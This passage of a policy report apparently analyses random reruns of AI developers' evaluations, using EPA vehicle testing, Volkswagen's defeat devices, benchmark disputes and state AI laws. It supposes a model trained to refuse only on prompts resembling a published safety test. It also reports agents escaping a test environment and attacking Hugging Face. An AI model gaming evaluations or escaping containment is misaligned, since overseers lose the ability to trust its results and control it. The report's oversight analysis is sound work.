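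Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who took the repeat measurements might have begun colluding with the auditors.

### Audit games between language models

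Two papers from 2026 put language models in the roles of inspected party and inspector. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, a trader agent proposes a trade and makes structured claims about its purpose and risk. A risk-manager agent audits a random share of the proposals and decides which to approve. The trader rarely got away with breaking the rules, even when the payoffs favoured doing so.

Doubling the penalty from 2 to 4 reduced the share of failed audits only from 20% to 17%. In another condition, the risk manager checked one of the four claims in each audited proposal. No audits failed, yet only 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked all four. The paper attributes the low rate to deterrence, but, as noted earlier, rule-breaking was about as rare without any audits. The strict approval rules or the training of the underlying model, GPT-4.1, may explain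 it better.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) used rewards and penalties to train two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, could challenge the program with a test designed to make it fail. Each copy's reward or penalty depended on whether the program was correct and whether the auditor had challenged it.

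Agarwal and colleagues' theoretical model contains the paradox of penalties, so they had a third program adjust the rewards during training by choosing among eight sets. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, compared with about 60% under the best fixed rewards. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, wrong programs made up 57% of responses with adjustable rewards and 84% with a simple fixed scheme. Some of this improvement came from the model declining more problems, and it solved fewer overall than under the fixed scheme.

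The experiment suggests that adjusting rewards can help in training, but it doesn't test the paradox. A test would require changing only the penalty and checking whether the auditor became less active. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Neither experiment is good evidence about companies. Wrong code is usually a mistake, so checking it shows little about how to deter deliberate lies. The trading agents all ran on the same model with fixed instructions and played separate rounds with no history, so a thousand rounds are more like asking one person the same question a thousand times than studying a thousand people. A company can remember how the checker behaved last year, and its owners, lawyers and employees may disagree about whether to lie.

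### From small plants to large developers

The participants in the field experiments were much smaller than leading AI developers. The Gujarat plants each had less than about $2 million in capital, and their auditors earned roughly $1,000 or less per audit. The Uruguayan firms were small or medium-sized, and the Danish sample consisted of individual taxpayers. A large developer can hire statisticians to estimate the chance that a rerun will expose a lie of a given size, and lawyers to dispute the result. It would probably respond less to a frightening letter, and more to the actual odds of being caught, than a small firm or an individual taxpayer would.

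Large developers may therefore behave more like the players in the models than most of the people in these experiments did. A checker shouldn't re-run evaluations less often than the deterrence condition requires in the hope that developers will overestimate the risk. Minnesota's high-income taxpayers are probably the best comparison, since they had more at stake and could afford advice, and they didn't report more when threatened with an audit that was certain to happen.

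A company's size also makes a lie harder to hide. An individual can hide cash earnings alone, but several employees of a developer might know that a published score was false, and any of them could tell the checker or a journalist, even after leaving the company. This gives outsiders a source of information a little like Denmark's third-party reports, but much less reliable, because employees depend on the company and don't have to report anything.

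People misreport much more when nobody else can check the figure. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI evaluations, and it appears in groups as different as Danish taxpayers and Gujarati auditors. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on what each party stood to gain and lose.

A checker could get more direct evidence by running its own experiment. There are too few leading developers to compare groups of companies, but the checker could randomly divide each company's evaluations into two groups and announce a low rerun rate for one and a high rate for the other. As in Gujarat, it would need accurate measurements from both groups. Suppose that developers added five points to a tenth of the scores in the low-rate group and to none in the high-rate group. With 2,000 questions per test, the checker would need about 180 reruns in each group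 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 questions per test, it would need about 550 reruns in each group. Developers that knew about the experiment might report accurately only until it ended.

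## Existing schemes that inspect firms or repeat their tests

Regulators in many industries check what companies report about themselves. The closest match to re-running AI evaluations is American vehicle testing. Carmakers run the official emissions and fuel-economy tests on their own cars, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them.

### How the EPA repeats carmakers' tests

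During an official test, the car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and analysers measure the exhaust. Federal regulations prescribe five of these patterns, called test cycles, which imitate city traffic, highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days and cold days.

The EPA confirms about 15% of all test results, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. The share has been fairly steady for at least a decade. *How Vehicles Are Tested*, a web page archived in 2013, put it at 10–15%, as did a 2020 EPA filing. In 2019 the agency ran 394 valid confirmatory tests on only 123 cars and light trucks, according to *EPA's National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory Has Taken Steps to Mitigate* (2021), by the agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General.

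The EPA sorts vehicles into "test groups" that share an emission control system and engine design. *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a page on TransportPolicy.net, reports that the agency picks about 10% of test groups at random for retesting and targets another 5%. The agency is more likely to target groups with new technology or an earlier problem. A carmaker whose model has neither therefore faces about a 10% chance of a retest.

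Under *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, the federal rule in force in August 2026, the EPA compares its own fuel-economy result with the carmaker's. If they agree, the EPA's figure becomes the official one. If they differ, the EPA repeats the test, for up to four tests in all, until two of its results agree or one of them matches the carmaker's. If neither happens, it rejects the test vehicle. The agency can also reject everything the carmaker has submitted until the carmaker proves its data are valid. Under the rule, the agency decides how large a gap is acceptable.

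Carmakers must sometimes run a second test themselves, for example if the same type of vehicle has failed an emission standard before. If the two fuel-economy results differ by 3% or more, the carmaker must test again or accept the lower result.

None of this punishes a carmaker for reporting a false figure. If the EPA only replaced the figure, the carmaker would lose only its gain, so the penalty *L* would be zero. The deterrence condition would then require a rerun probability of 1/*w*, so the EPA would have to repeat every test with a method that always detects a false figure.

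The punishments come from other parts of the law. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) explains that a carmaker can't sell a model without an EPA certificate, and that the threat of withholding one gives the agency strong leverage in negotiations. The maximum fine for breaking the emission rules was $45,268 per vehicle in 2017. With a 10% chance of a rerun and no false alarms, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain to deter a single false result, or 11.5 times if reruns miss a fifth of false results.

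### Hyundai and Kia

Before a laboratory test, technicians set how strongly the rollers resist the car's wheels. The setting depends on the car's road load, the total force that slows it on a smooth, level road. To measure this, a driver accelerates to high speed on an outdoor track, shifts into neutral and records how quickly the car slows. If a carmaker reports too low a road load, the car burns less fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

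In 2012 the EPA ran its own track tests on vehicles from many manufacturers. It found that Hyundai and Kia, which shared a testing group, had reported road loads that were too low. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies tested at temperatures where their cars coasted farther, prepared the tyres to give the best results, and picked favourable runs instead of averaging a large number. In some cases they relied mainly on runs with a tailwind.

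Repeating the laboratory test with the companies' own road-load figures would have reproduced the error. Re-running an AI evaluation with the developer's own scoring code would likewise reproduce any errors in that code, so a checker needs to examine the code as well as run it.

In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel-economy ratings of many of their cars. Two years later they settled the government's claims, which covered about 1.2 million vehicles. They agreed to pay a $100 million fine, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and to spend about $50 million on audits and better testing. They also gave up more than $200 million worth of emission credits, which carmakers earn by beating emission standards and can sell to each other. Separately, they paid car owners hundreds of dollars per vehicle in compensation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hyundai-Kia, the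 EPA, and 100 Million Reasons to Take Fuel Economy Seriously*.

Forfeiting the credits put the companies back where honest figures would have left them, so the credits count as the gain *G* in the deterrence condition, not as part of the penalty *L*. If the gain is $200 million and the penalty is the $150 million in fines and corrective work, deterrence requires a 57% chance of exposure. If the companies also paid $300 for each vehicle, the penalty would rise by about $355 million and the required chance would fall to 28%, still well above the EPA's rate. Damage to the companies' reputations would reduce it further, but $200 million probably understates the gain, since better ratings also help to sell cars, and a larger gain would raise the required chance.

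However, the companies had used their flattering method on 13 test groups. If the EPA had measured road load in a random 10% of all test groups, it would have had about a 75% chance of picking at least one of those 13. A penalty of about 70 million would then have been enough, less than half of what the companies paid in fines and corrective work.

A carmaker that understated the road load of only one test group would be much harder to deter. Its gain would be about 15 million, a thirteenth of the total. With a 10% chance of a check, the penalty would have to be about 140 million, but a thirteenth of the actual fine and corrective costs is less than 12 million. So a 10% rate can work well against a misleading method that a company uses everywhere, but deterring a single false number at that rate requires a large fixed penalty.

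The fine came to about $85 per vehicle. Even the Clean Air Act's original maximum of $25,000 per vehicle would in theory have allowed a fine of almost $30 billion. A checker that estimates *L* from the legal maximum could therefore set its rerun rate far too low.

### Volkswagen

Repeating the official test could not expose Volkswagen's fraud, because the company had programmed its diesel cars to detect the standard test cycles. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned off key functions in normal driving, when cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the standards allowed. The detection power *w* was effectively zero, so the EPA couldn't have deterred the fraud by running more standard tests or threatening a larger fine.

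The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) records the agency's explanation for missing the cheating. The agency said that diesels were a very small part of the car market, that Volkswagen hadn't disclosed the software as the law required, and that its own confirmatory tests used only the standard cycles. Outside experts added that people had assumed American penalties and the risk to a company's reputation would be enough to prevent fraud.

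Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud by measuring emissions from diesel cars in real use rather than under official test conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned the study from West Virginia University, and the results alerted the EPA in 2014. California's regulator then ran its own tests. Remote sensors in Colorado had already recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens, but analysts recognised this only in retrospect. By January 2017 the US Department of Justice's case had led to $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties and the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees.

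The EPA has since added what it calls special testing, in which it varies the standard cycles, invents new ones and measures emissions on the road with portable equipment. The Inspector General advised the agency to tell carmakers roughly what to expect without revealing its methods. In January 2017, after the new screening began, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in some of its diesel vehicles.

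An AI developer could cheat as Volkswagen did by training a model to refuse dangerous requests only when they resemble a published safety test. Rerunning the test with the same prompts would reproduce the false result. To detect the cheating, the checker would have to reword some prompts or write new ones. This would also change an honest developer's score, so the checker would have to allow a larger difference between the reported and rerun scores or first measure how much rewording affects other models.

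Special testing takes staff and money. The EPA Office of Inspector General saw a risk that the agency would drop it when budgets were tight, and recommended formal procedures to make that less likely. This is the commitment problem again, but here the agency could keep rerunning tests at the same rate and still lose its ability to detect fraud if it dropped special testing.

Earlier cases also suggest that a regulator needs more than one kind of test. He and Jin review six major American emissions cases from 1978 to 2015, and certification testing helped uncover only one of them, Toyota's in 2003. State vehicle inspections, EPA research and investigations, and independent tests uncovered the others. He and Jin picked these cases for the lessons they offer, so the proportion could differ among ordinary violations.

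### Inspections that firms can predict

Other inspectors visit firms instead of repeating their tests. Studies of these visits show how firms behave when they can tell that a check is unlikely.

State inspectors must visit every American nursing home at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. They don't announce the date, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi and colleagues used this pattern to study how homes respond to the risk of an inspection. They measured effort from daily payroll records for 2017–2019 and from data on the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. They measured patients' survival from Medicare records for 2013–2019. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections, allowing for changes that affected all homes in the same week.

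The homes' effort was high but falling for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might still return to check that the home had corrected any problems. It stayed low until about week 35 and then rose as the next inspection became likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. The homes didn't seem to be admitting healthier patients when survival was better. Homes in states with shorter gaps between inspections also increased their effort sooner, which suggests they were responding to the risk of inspection.

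Gandhi and colleagues use these results in a model of how homes choose their effort, and estimate that the threat of inspections saves 886 lives a year. Making the dates unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save about 10% more lives, the same gain as from 10% more inspections. (The November 2025 version put this at 12%.) Regulators would have about 2.7% less information about the homes' quality in an average week. These figures are simulated because no state in the study has tried random dates.

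Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied a more immediate kind of warning. Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops one to three times a year without notice. In hotels, grocery stores and food courts, inspectors often visit several food businesses on the same day, so all but the first may know that an inspector is in the building. Makofske used 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses, from October 2015 to March 2018, to compare each business's results on days when it was the only one inspected in its building with its results on days when it was one of several.

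When a business had the only inspection that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The most serious violations were rare, so the 16.3% increase was only about 0.03 per inspection, from an average of 0.17. Makofske considers the estimates a lower bound, because the first business inspected on a shared day still has no warning. But inspectors with several kitchens to visit may also look less closely at each, and the study can't separate this effect from that of advance warning.

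Both effects are modest compared with what a developer could gain from knowing which results a checker will skip. A developer can change a reported number in seconds, whereas a nursing home can't easily hire and train staff in a week and a kitchen can't fix everything while the inspector is next door. The Los Angeles result is a better guide to what might happen after the developer has filed its report. If a checker asks for access to one model at a time, the developer may take the first request as a warning and prepare for the others, for example by substituting different models.

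### Why detected cases reveal little about cheating

Nursing homes are unusual because payroll records show what happens between inspections. In most schemes, the regulator sees a firm's behaviour only when it checks, and an undetected false report leaves the same record as an honest one. Before the 2014 study, Volkswagen's diesels appeared to meet the standards because they passed the official tests.

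Suppose a checker re-runs a random 100 of 1,000 results and exposes two misreports. If reruns catch 80% of false results, the best estimate is that 25 of the 1,000 are false. If they catch only 10%, the best estimate is 200. The checker can find out which estimate is closer only by measuring what share of false results its reruns catch, for instance by planting some. The estimate would be even less reliable if the checker had chosen results that looked suspicious instead of a random sample.

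The EPA's laboratory closed from March to September 2020 because of the pandemic, and the agency ran confirmatory tests on only 42 cars and light trucks that year, about a third of the 2019 number. Agency officials told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the lost testing "certainly did increase the risk of noncompliance", but they couldn't quantify the effect. They were still finding about as many potential violations as before.

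The missing tests may still have made a difference. Cases often take a year or more to develop, so some of those from 2020 probably began with earlier tests. Carmakers had also closed factories, and the EPA had shifted its remaining tests towards the riskiest vehicles. The effect of testing is also hard to isolate in the years after the Volkswagen scandal, because the EPA introduced special testing just as carmakers learned how large the penalties could be. If cheating fell, nobody could tell from the EPA's records which change was responsible. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, researchers had a randomly chosen comparison group and independent measurements of both groups.

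### Rerun shares and penalties in practice

The next table compares the three schemes. Only the first repeats tests that companies have already run and reported.

| Scheme | What the regulator checks | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle testing | 10–15% of carmakers' results, about two-thirds of them chosen at random | Its own figures, permission to sell a model, and fines of up to $45,268 per vehicle (2017) |
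| US nursing homes | Every home, about once a year | Fines, public funding and its published rating |
| Los Angeles food businesses | Every business, one to three times a year | Its health grade, which most must display in the window |

A regulator can evidently keep repeating 10–15% of an industry's tests for more than ten years. In Gujarat, repeat measurements covered 20% of readings, but only during a two-year experiment. Nuclear inspectors don't check a standard share of items, because their sample size depends on how many items a state would have to falsify.

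The EPA's confirmatory rate of 10–15% is below the 25% in the main worked example, where the penalty was four times the gain. This doesn't show that the lower rate is enough to deter misreporting, because the EPA also relies on other checks. In 2019 carmakers had to test 2,132 vehicles that customers were already driving, and the agency tested another 93 itself. A carmaker that cheated in the first test could still fail a later one, so its overall chance of exposure was higher than the confirmatory rate. An AI checker that copied the EPA's rate without these later tests would have a weaker deterrent.

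Outsiders also can't easily check whether the EPA has kept to its rate. As of March 2025, the latest report listed on the EPA's *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* page covered the 2014–2017 model years. Carmakers know when the agency has asked for one of their cars, but they need industry-wide figures to judge the overall rate. An AI checker could publish the number of reruns and their outcomes every year, which would make a cut in the rate much harder to hide.

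## Gains, penalties and rerun rates for AI developers today

No regulator regularly re-runs a share of AI developers' evaluations, as the EPA does with carmakers' tests, so there is no record of exposed misreports from which to estimate the gain or the penalty. Some terms in the deterrence condition can still be filled in, because statutes set the maximum fines, a few testers have published what their evaluations cost, and the noise in benchmarks can be used to estimate roughly how likely a re-run is to detect a false result. The gain from a false result is still a guess, and the best figures for lost reputation come from other industries.

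### When outsiders got different results

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch found that the released model solved about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, so any difference above about six points would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But there are other possible explanations, and none suggests that OpenAI invented its number. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and that the two sets of problems were different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 in December, said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had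 tested. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, beside the headline one.

The case shows that the false-alarm rates calculated earlier are too low. A rate of 5% accounts only for chance differences between two runs of the same test. A checker with a different version of the model or a different set-up could flag an honest developer nearly every time.

Meta's Llama 4 caused a bigger dispute in the same month. On the website LMArena, people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second in the site's ranking. Meta's announcement mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had earned this score, but Meta hadn't released that version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what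 it expected from developers, and changed the policy.

Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is better evidence of intent than the gap in rankings, although he did not lead the Llama team. The score was accurate for the model tested, so a checker who re-ran the test on that model would have confirmed it and missed what was misleading about it. To catch this, a checker has to test the version that customers get, or at least make the developer state which version it tested.

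*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with the same ranking. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena, whose rules let developers publish their best score and withhold the rest. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. Meta's position resembled that of the simulated firm that made five estimates and reported the highest. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. One rerun of the winner, as noisy as the original test, would expose this inflation only about 40% of the time. Some variants were probably better than others, so less of the winner's lead would have been luck.

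Outsiders found both gaps by testing a released model, without special access. The most prominent disputes of 2026, described below, concern safety statements that critics call missing or misleading, not scores that someone failed to reproduce.

### Maximum fines for false reports

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, roughly defined as the risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

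| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Outside check of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None required |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yearly audit of compliance |
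| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can test a model |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. A developer that used this summary to hide a dangerous capability would be making the kind of statement the law bans. An inflated programming score would normally fall outside all three state laws because it is unrelated to catastrophic risk, though general laws against misleading advertising might cover it.

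New York first set its maximum fine at $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, then cut both by 90% in an amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's legislators also started at $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. They then lowered the figure and exempted developers' statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The final maximum is $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

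EU rules require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, and the Commission can request this documentation. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply, or that refuses it access to evaluate the model. The rules do not obviously cover a false score in a press release unless the developer repeats it to the Commission.

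### OpenAI and the first year of SB 53

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and requires the company to follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied.

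If a court agreed with the Midas Project on all three counts, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The accusation concerns results that OpenAI didn't publish, and a checker can notice a missing section without rerunning an evaluation. A company that wants to hide something may be safer leaving it out than lying about it. A checker should therefore start from a list of the results that each report must contain.

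California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure environments. It cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not apply to the attack.

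The size of the penalty depends partly on which law is applied. California's unfair-competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted every misled customer as a separate violation. Counted that way, 80,000 misled customers would bring the fine to $200 million, the penalty in the main worked example. Nobody yet knows how a court would count violations for a statement about AI safety. As of December 2026, no state appears to have fined a developer under the new bans on false statements, and only California's is in force.

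### What rerun rates the fines imply

Take the usual gain of $50 million and a detection power of 0.8, and leave out false alarms, which hardly change the result. Both numbers are assumptions. With a fine of $1 million and no other loss, the deterrence condition gives

50 / [0.8 × (50 + 1)] ≈ 123%.

So California's maximum fine would not deter this lie even if a checker re-ran every result. The developer would still get away with it one time in five, which makes the expected gain $10 million and the expected fine $0.8 million.

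For the EU, suppose that the developer has a worldwide turnover of $30 billion. The maximum fine is 3% of that, or $900 million, and the required rate is

50 / [0.8 × (50 + 900)] ≈ 7%.

The next table adds some penalties in between.

| Penalty for a false result | Amount (millions) | Rerun rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | 1 | impossible |
| All three states' maximums for a repeat offender | 7 | impossible |
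| New York's original maximum for a first violation | 10 | impossible |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation | 30 | 78% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | 90 | 45% |
| EU maximum | 900 | 7% |

With these assumptions, the penalty must exceed $12.5 million for any rerun rate to deter misreporting. The cut from $10 million to $1 million made no difference to a developer with $50 million at stake, since neither fine would have deterred it. The cut from $30 million to $3 million did matter, because only the larger fine exceeds the threshold. Fines for separate violations can add up, and a prosecutor might treat each false result as a separate violation. But under New York's law, a developer would need to commit 68 violations to face fines of $200 million.

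The 7% is a best case because it assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine every time. The Hyundai and Kia settlement, by contrast, was a tiny fraction of what American law allowed. If the Commission imposed the full $900 million in one proven case out of ten and the developer kept its gain in the others, the required rerun rate would be 66%.

The gain could also be much larger than $50 million, which a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion takes in about every 15 hours. If an honest result would delay a release by a month and lose the company a tenth of that month's revenue, misreporting would gain it $250 million. The required rerun rate would then be 27% at the maximum EU penalty and 92% at a tenth of the maximum.

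Misreporting is even harder to deter when results are near a capability threshold. In the earlier example, a developer gained $150 million by hiding two points, and a rerun with 500 fresh questions had a power of only 0.16. A checker would have to re-run 89% of such results even if detection always led to a $900 million fine. A longer test would help much more than a larger fine. With 2,000 questions, power rises to 0.35 and the required rerun rate falls to 41%.

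### Lost customers and reputation

A developer caught lying about a score would lose more than the fine. Customers might cancel contracts, investors might ask for better terms, and people would trust its next results less. No one seems to have measured these losses for an AI developer. The Llama 4 episode doesn't show how large they are, because customers who turned away from Meta's models may simply have found them disappointing.

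Better evidence comes from companies that misstated their accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 companies that US regulators pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. When the truth came out, companies lost the market value they had gained by misreporting and, on average, another $3.08 for each dollar of that gain. Only $0.36 of the $3.08 came from legal penalties, while $2.71 came from lost reputation, which they define as lower sales and higher costs of financing and contracting.

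In the deterrence condition, the first dollar is the gain *G* and the other $3.08 is the penalty *L*. With a detection power of 0.8, the required rerun rate is 1/(0.8 × 4.08), or about 31%. If legal penalties were the only loss, the required rate would be 92%. For the developer with $50 million to gain, a reputational loss in the same proportion would be about $136 million. With that loss and California's $1 million fine combined, the required rate would be 34%. The fine alone could not deter misreporting at any rerun rate.

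I would not rely heavily on the 31%. The companies in the study had deceived their investors about money, and regulators had pursued them. A developer that overstated a programming score by five points might get a week of bad press, and customers who chose the model for other reasons might not leave.

Reputation probably protects people even less when a developer hides a dangerous capability. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little sign of a separate reputational loss. A likely reason is that pollution mostly hurts people who don't buy from the company. A model that could help someone make a weapon also mostly endangers people who aren't its customers. Its paying customers may not mind that the developer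 understated the danger, and some may be glad that it skipped a safeguard. If a developer gains $150 million by misreporting and loses no reputation, the state fines don't deter it, and the EU maximum fine deters it only if the rerun rate is at least 18%.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how companies and governments responded to outside testers' findings in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, companies publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%). In a larger group of 211 adverse findings, 40 led to some documented reaction from policymakers, and only one led to binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly, which this method can't detect. A finding that a model is risky is also different from a finding that its developer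 lied. Still, given this record, a developer would expect little penalty from an outsider's report.

The checker can influence this part of the penalty. Customers can't punish a misreport they never hear about, so the checker should publish every confirmed one where buyers will see it.

### The cost of a rerun

Computing costs are low for most tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as programming and web browsing cost about $40,000 in total. At a little under $2 each, 2,000 attempts would cost about $3,700. Question-and-answer tests can cost less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis told *TechCrunch* in 2025 that it had spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1, then an expensive model, on seven benchmarks.

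Prices have changed since then, and longer tasks cost more. The most expensive evaluations use human participants. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, a checker has to recruit and supervise participants and wait for the results, and it can't do that for a quarter of everything developers publish. It could instead re-score the original records and repeat the whole trial only rarely.

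Earlier examples assumed that a rerun costs the checker $1 million. At these prices, almost all of that would have to be staff time, legal negotiation and secure access to the model. If standard procedures cut the total to $100,000, misreporting in the equilibrium without commitment would fall from 6.25% of results to about 0.6%. Making access routine would therefore reduce misreporting far more than making computing cheaper.

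### Who can get access

Anyone can use the developer's paid service to test a released model and check many of its capability scores, if the developer has described its test set-up. This access isn't enough to check results from tests that the developer ran before release or with the safeguards switched off.

American law gives little help to a checker who wants to rerun a developer's evaluations. California's SB 53 requires no independent audit, as Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), written by an advocacy group, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. New York only makes developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Its law also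 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, which would help a checker who went back to old reports, but this duty doesn't cover the model or the scoring code.

Even an attorney general may struggle to get information from a developer. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the July attack and similar incidents mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If a developer can treat a rerun request the same way, the checker's announced rerun rate has little effect. The simplest remedy is to count a refusal or a long delay as a failed rerun. The EU comes close to this by making refusal of access an offence in itself. But the Commission's power to test models is meant for cases where documents aren't enough or where it suspects a serious risk, not for random reruns.

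Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish its summaries of test results in a machine-readable format to make them easier to verify. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on false statements, so an auditor could reasonably decide to repeat some tests to check compliance. The law doesn't require the auditor to do so or set a share of results to re-run.

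The developer also picks and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. The law forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the findings, but unlike the Gujarat reform, it doesn't assign auditors at random.

### What audit proposals say about repeating tests

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, using procedures that others can reproduce wherever feasible. They also think auditors should choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has selected. This would catch problems that rerunning the same test would miss, such as the test being too easy. In their executive summary, they don't specify what share of results auditors should rerun.

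Their most useful idea for estimating detection power is a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. If that is right, a checker today can't be sure that the model it receives is the one in the report. The 0.8 used above may be fair for a developer that made up a number and hoped nobody would check, but it is much too high for one prepared to swap models.

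*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) is a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while governments check the claims. Scott Singer and his coauthors want California to build up the evaluators who could do this. Their summary doesn't give a rerun rate or discuss how likely a check must be to make lying unprofitable for a company. "Verify" could mean anything from reading a report to repeating every test in it, and these would deter misreporting to very different degrees.

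### Objections to using the model

The deterrence model comes from tax enforcement, but it also suits an industry with few companies, because its condition describes one developer deciding about one result and doesn't need a large population. Tax agencies deal with millions of people and can estimate how many of them cheat, while a checker of frontier AI might deal with five developers and never see enough cases to make such an estimate. Having few developers also makes high rerun rates affordable. If five developers each published four reports a year with 40 results apiece, a 25% rate would mean rerunning 200 of the 800 results. At $100,000 each, the reruns would cost $20 million a year. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and they could in principle recover the cost of reruns the same way.

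In a small industry, governments may come to depend on one of the companies. A threat to ban a developer's models isn't credible if that developer runs half the civil service's software. Fines and public corrections are easier to carry out than a ban.

A second objection is that nobody knows how much a developer gains by misreporting. That is true, and the gain is the least certain number in this section. However, the checker can calculate the largest gain its policy would deter. With a detection power of 0.8 and a rerun rate of 25%, that is a quarter of the penalty. California's fine alone then deters gains of up to $250,000, and the EU maximum deters gains of up to $225 million. The first figure is clearly too low for a major release, even without an exact estimate of the gain. The second might be enough for most results, though not for one that would delay an important model by a month.

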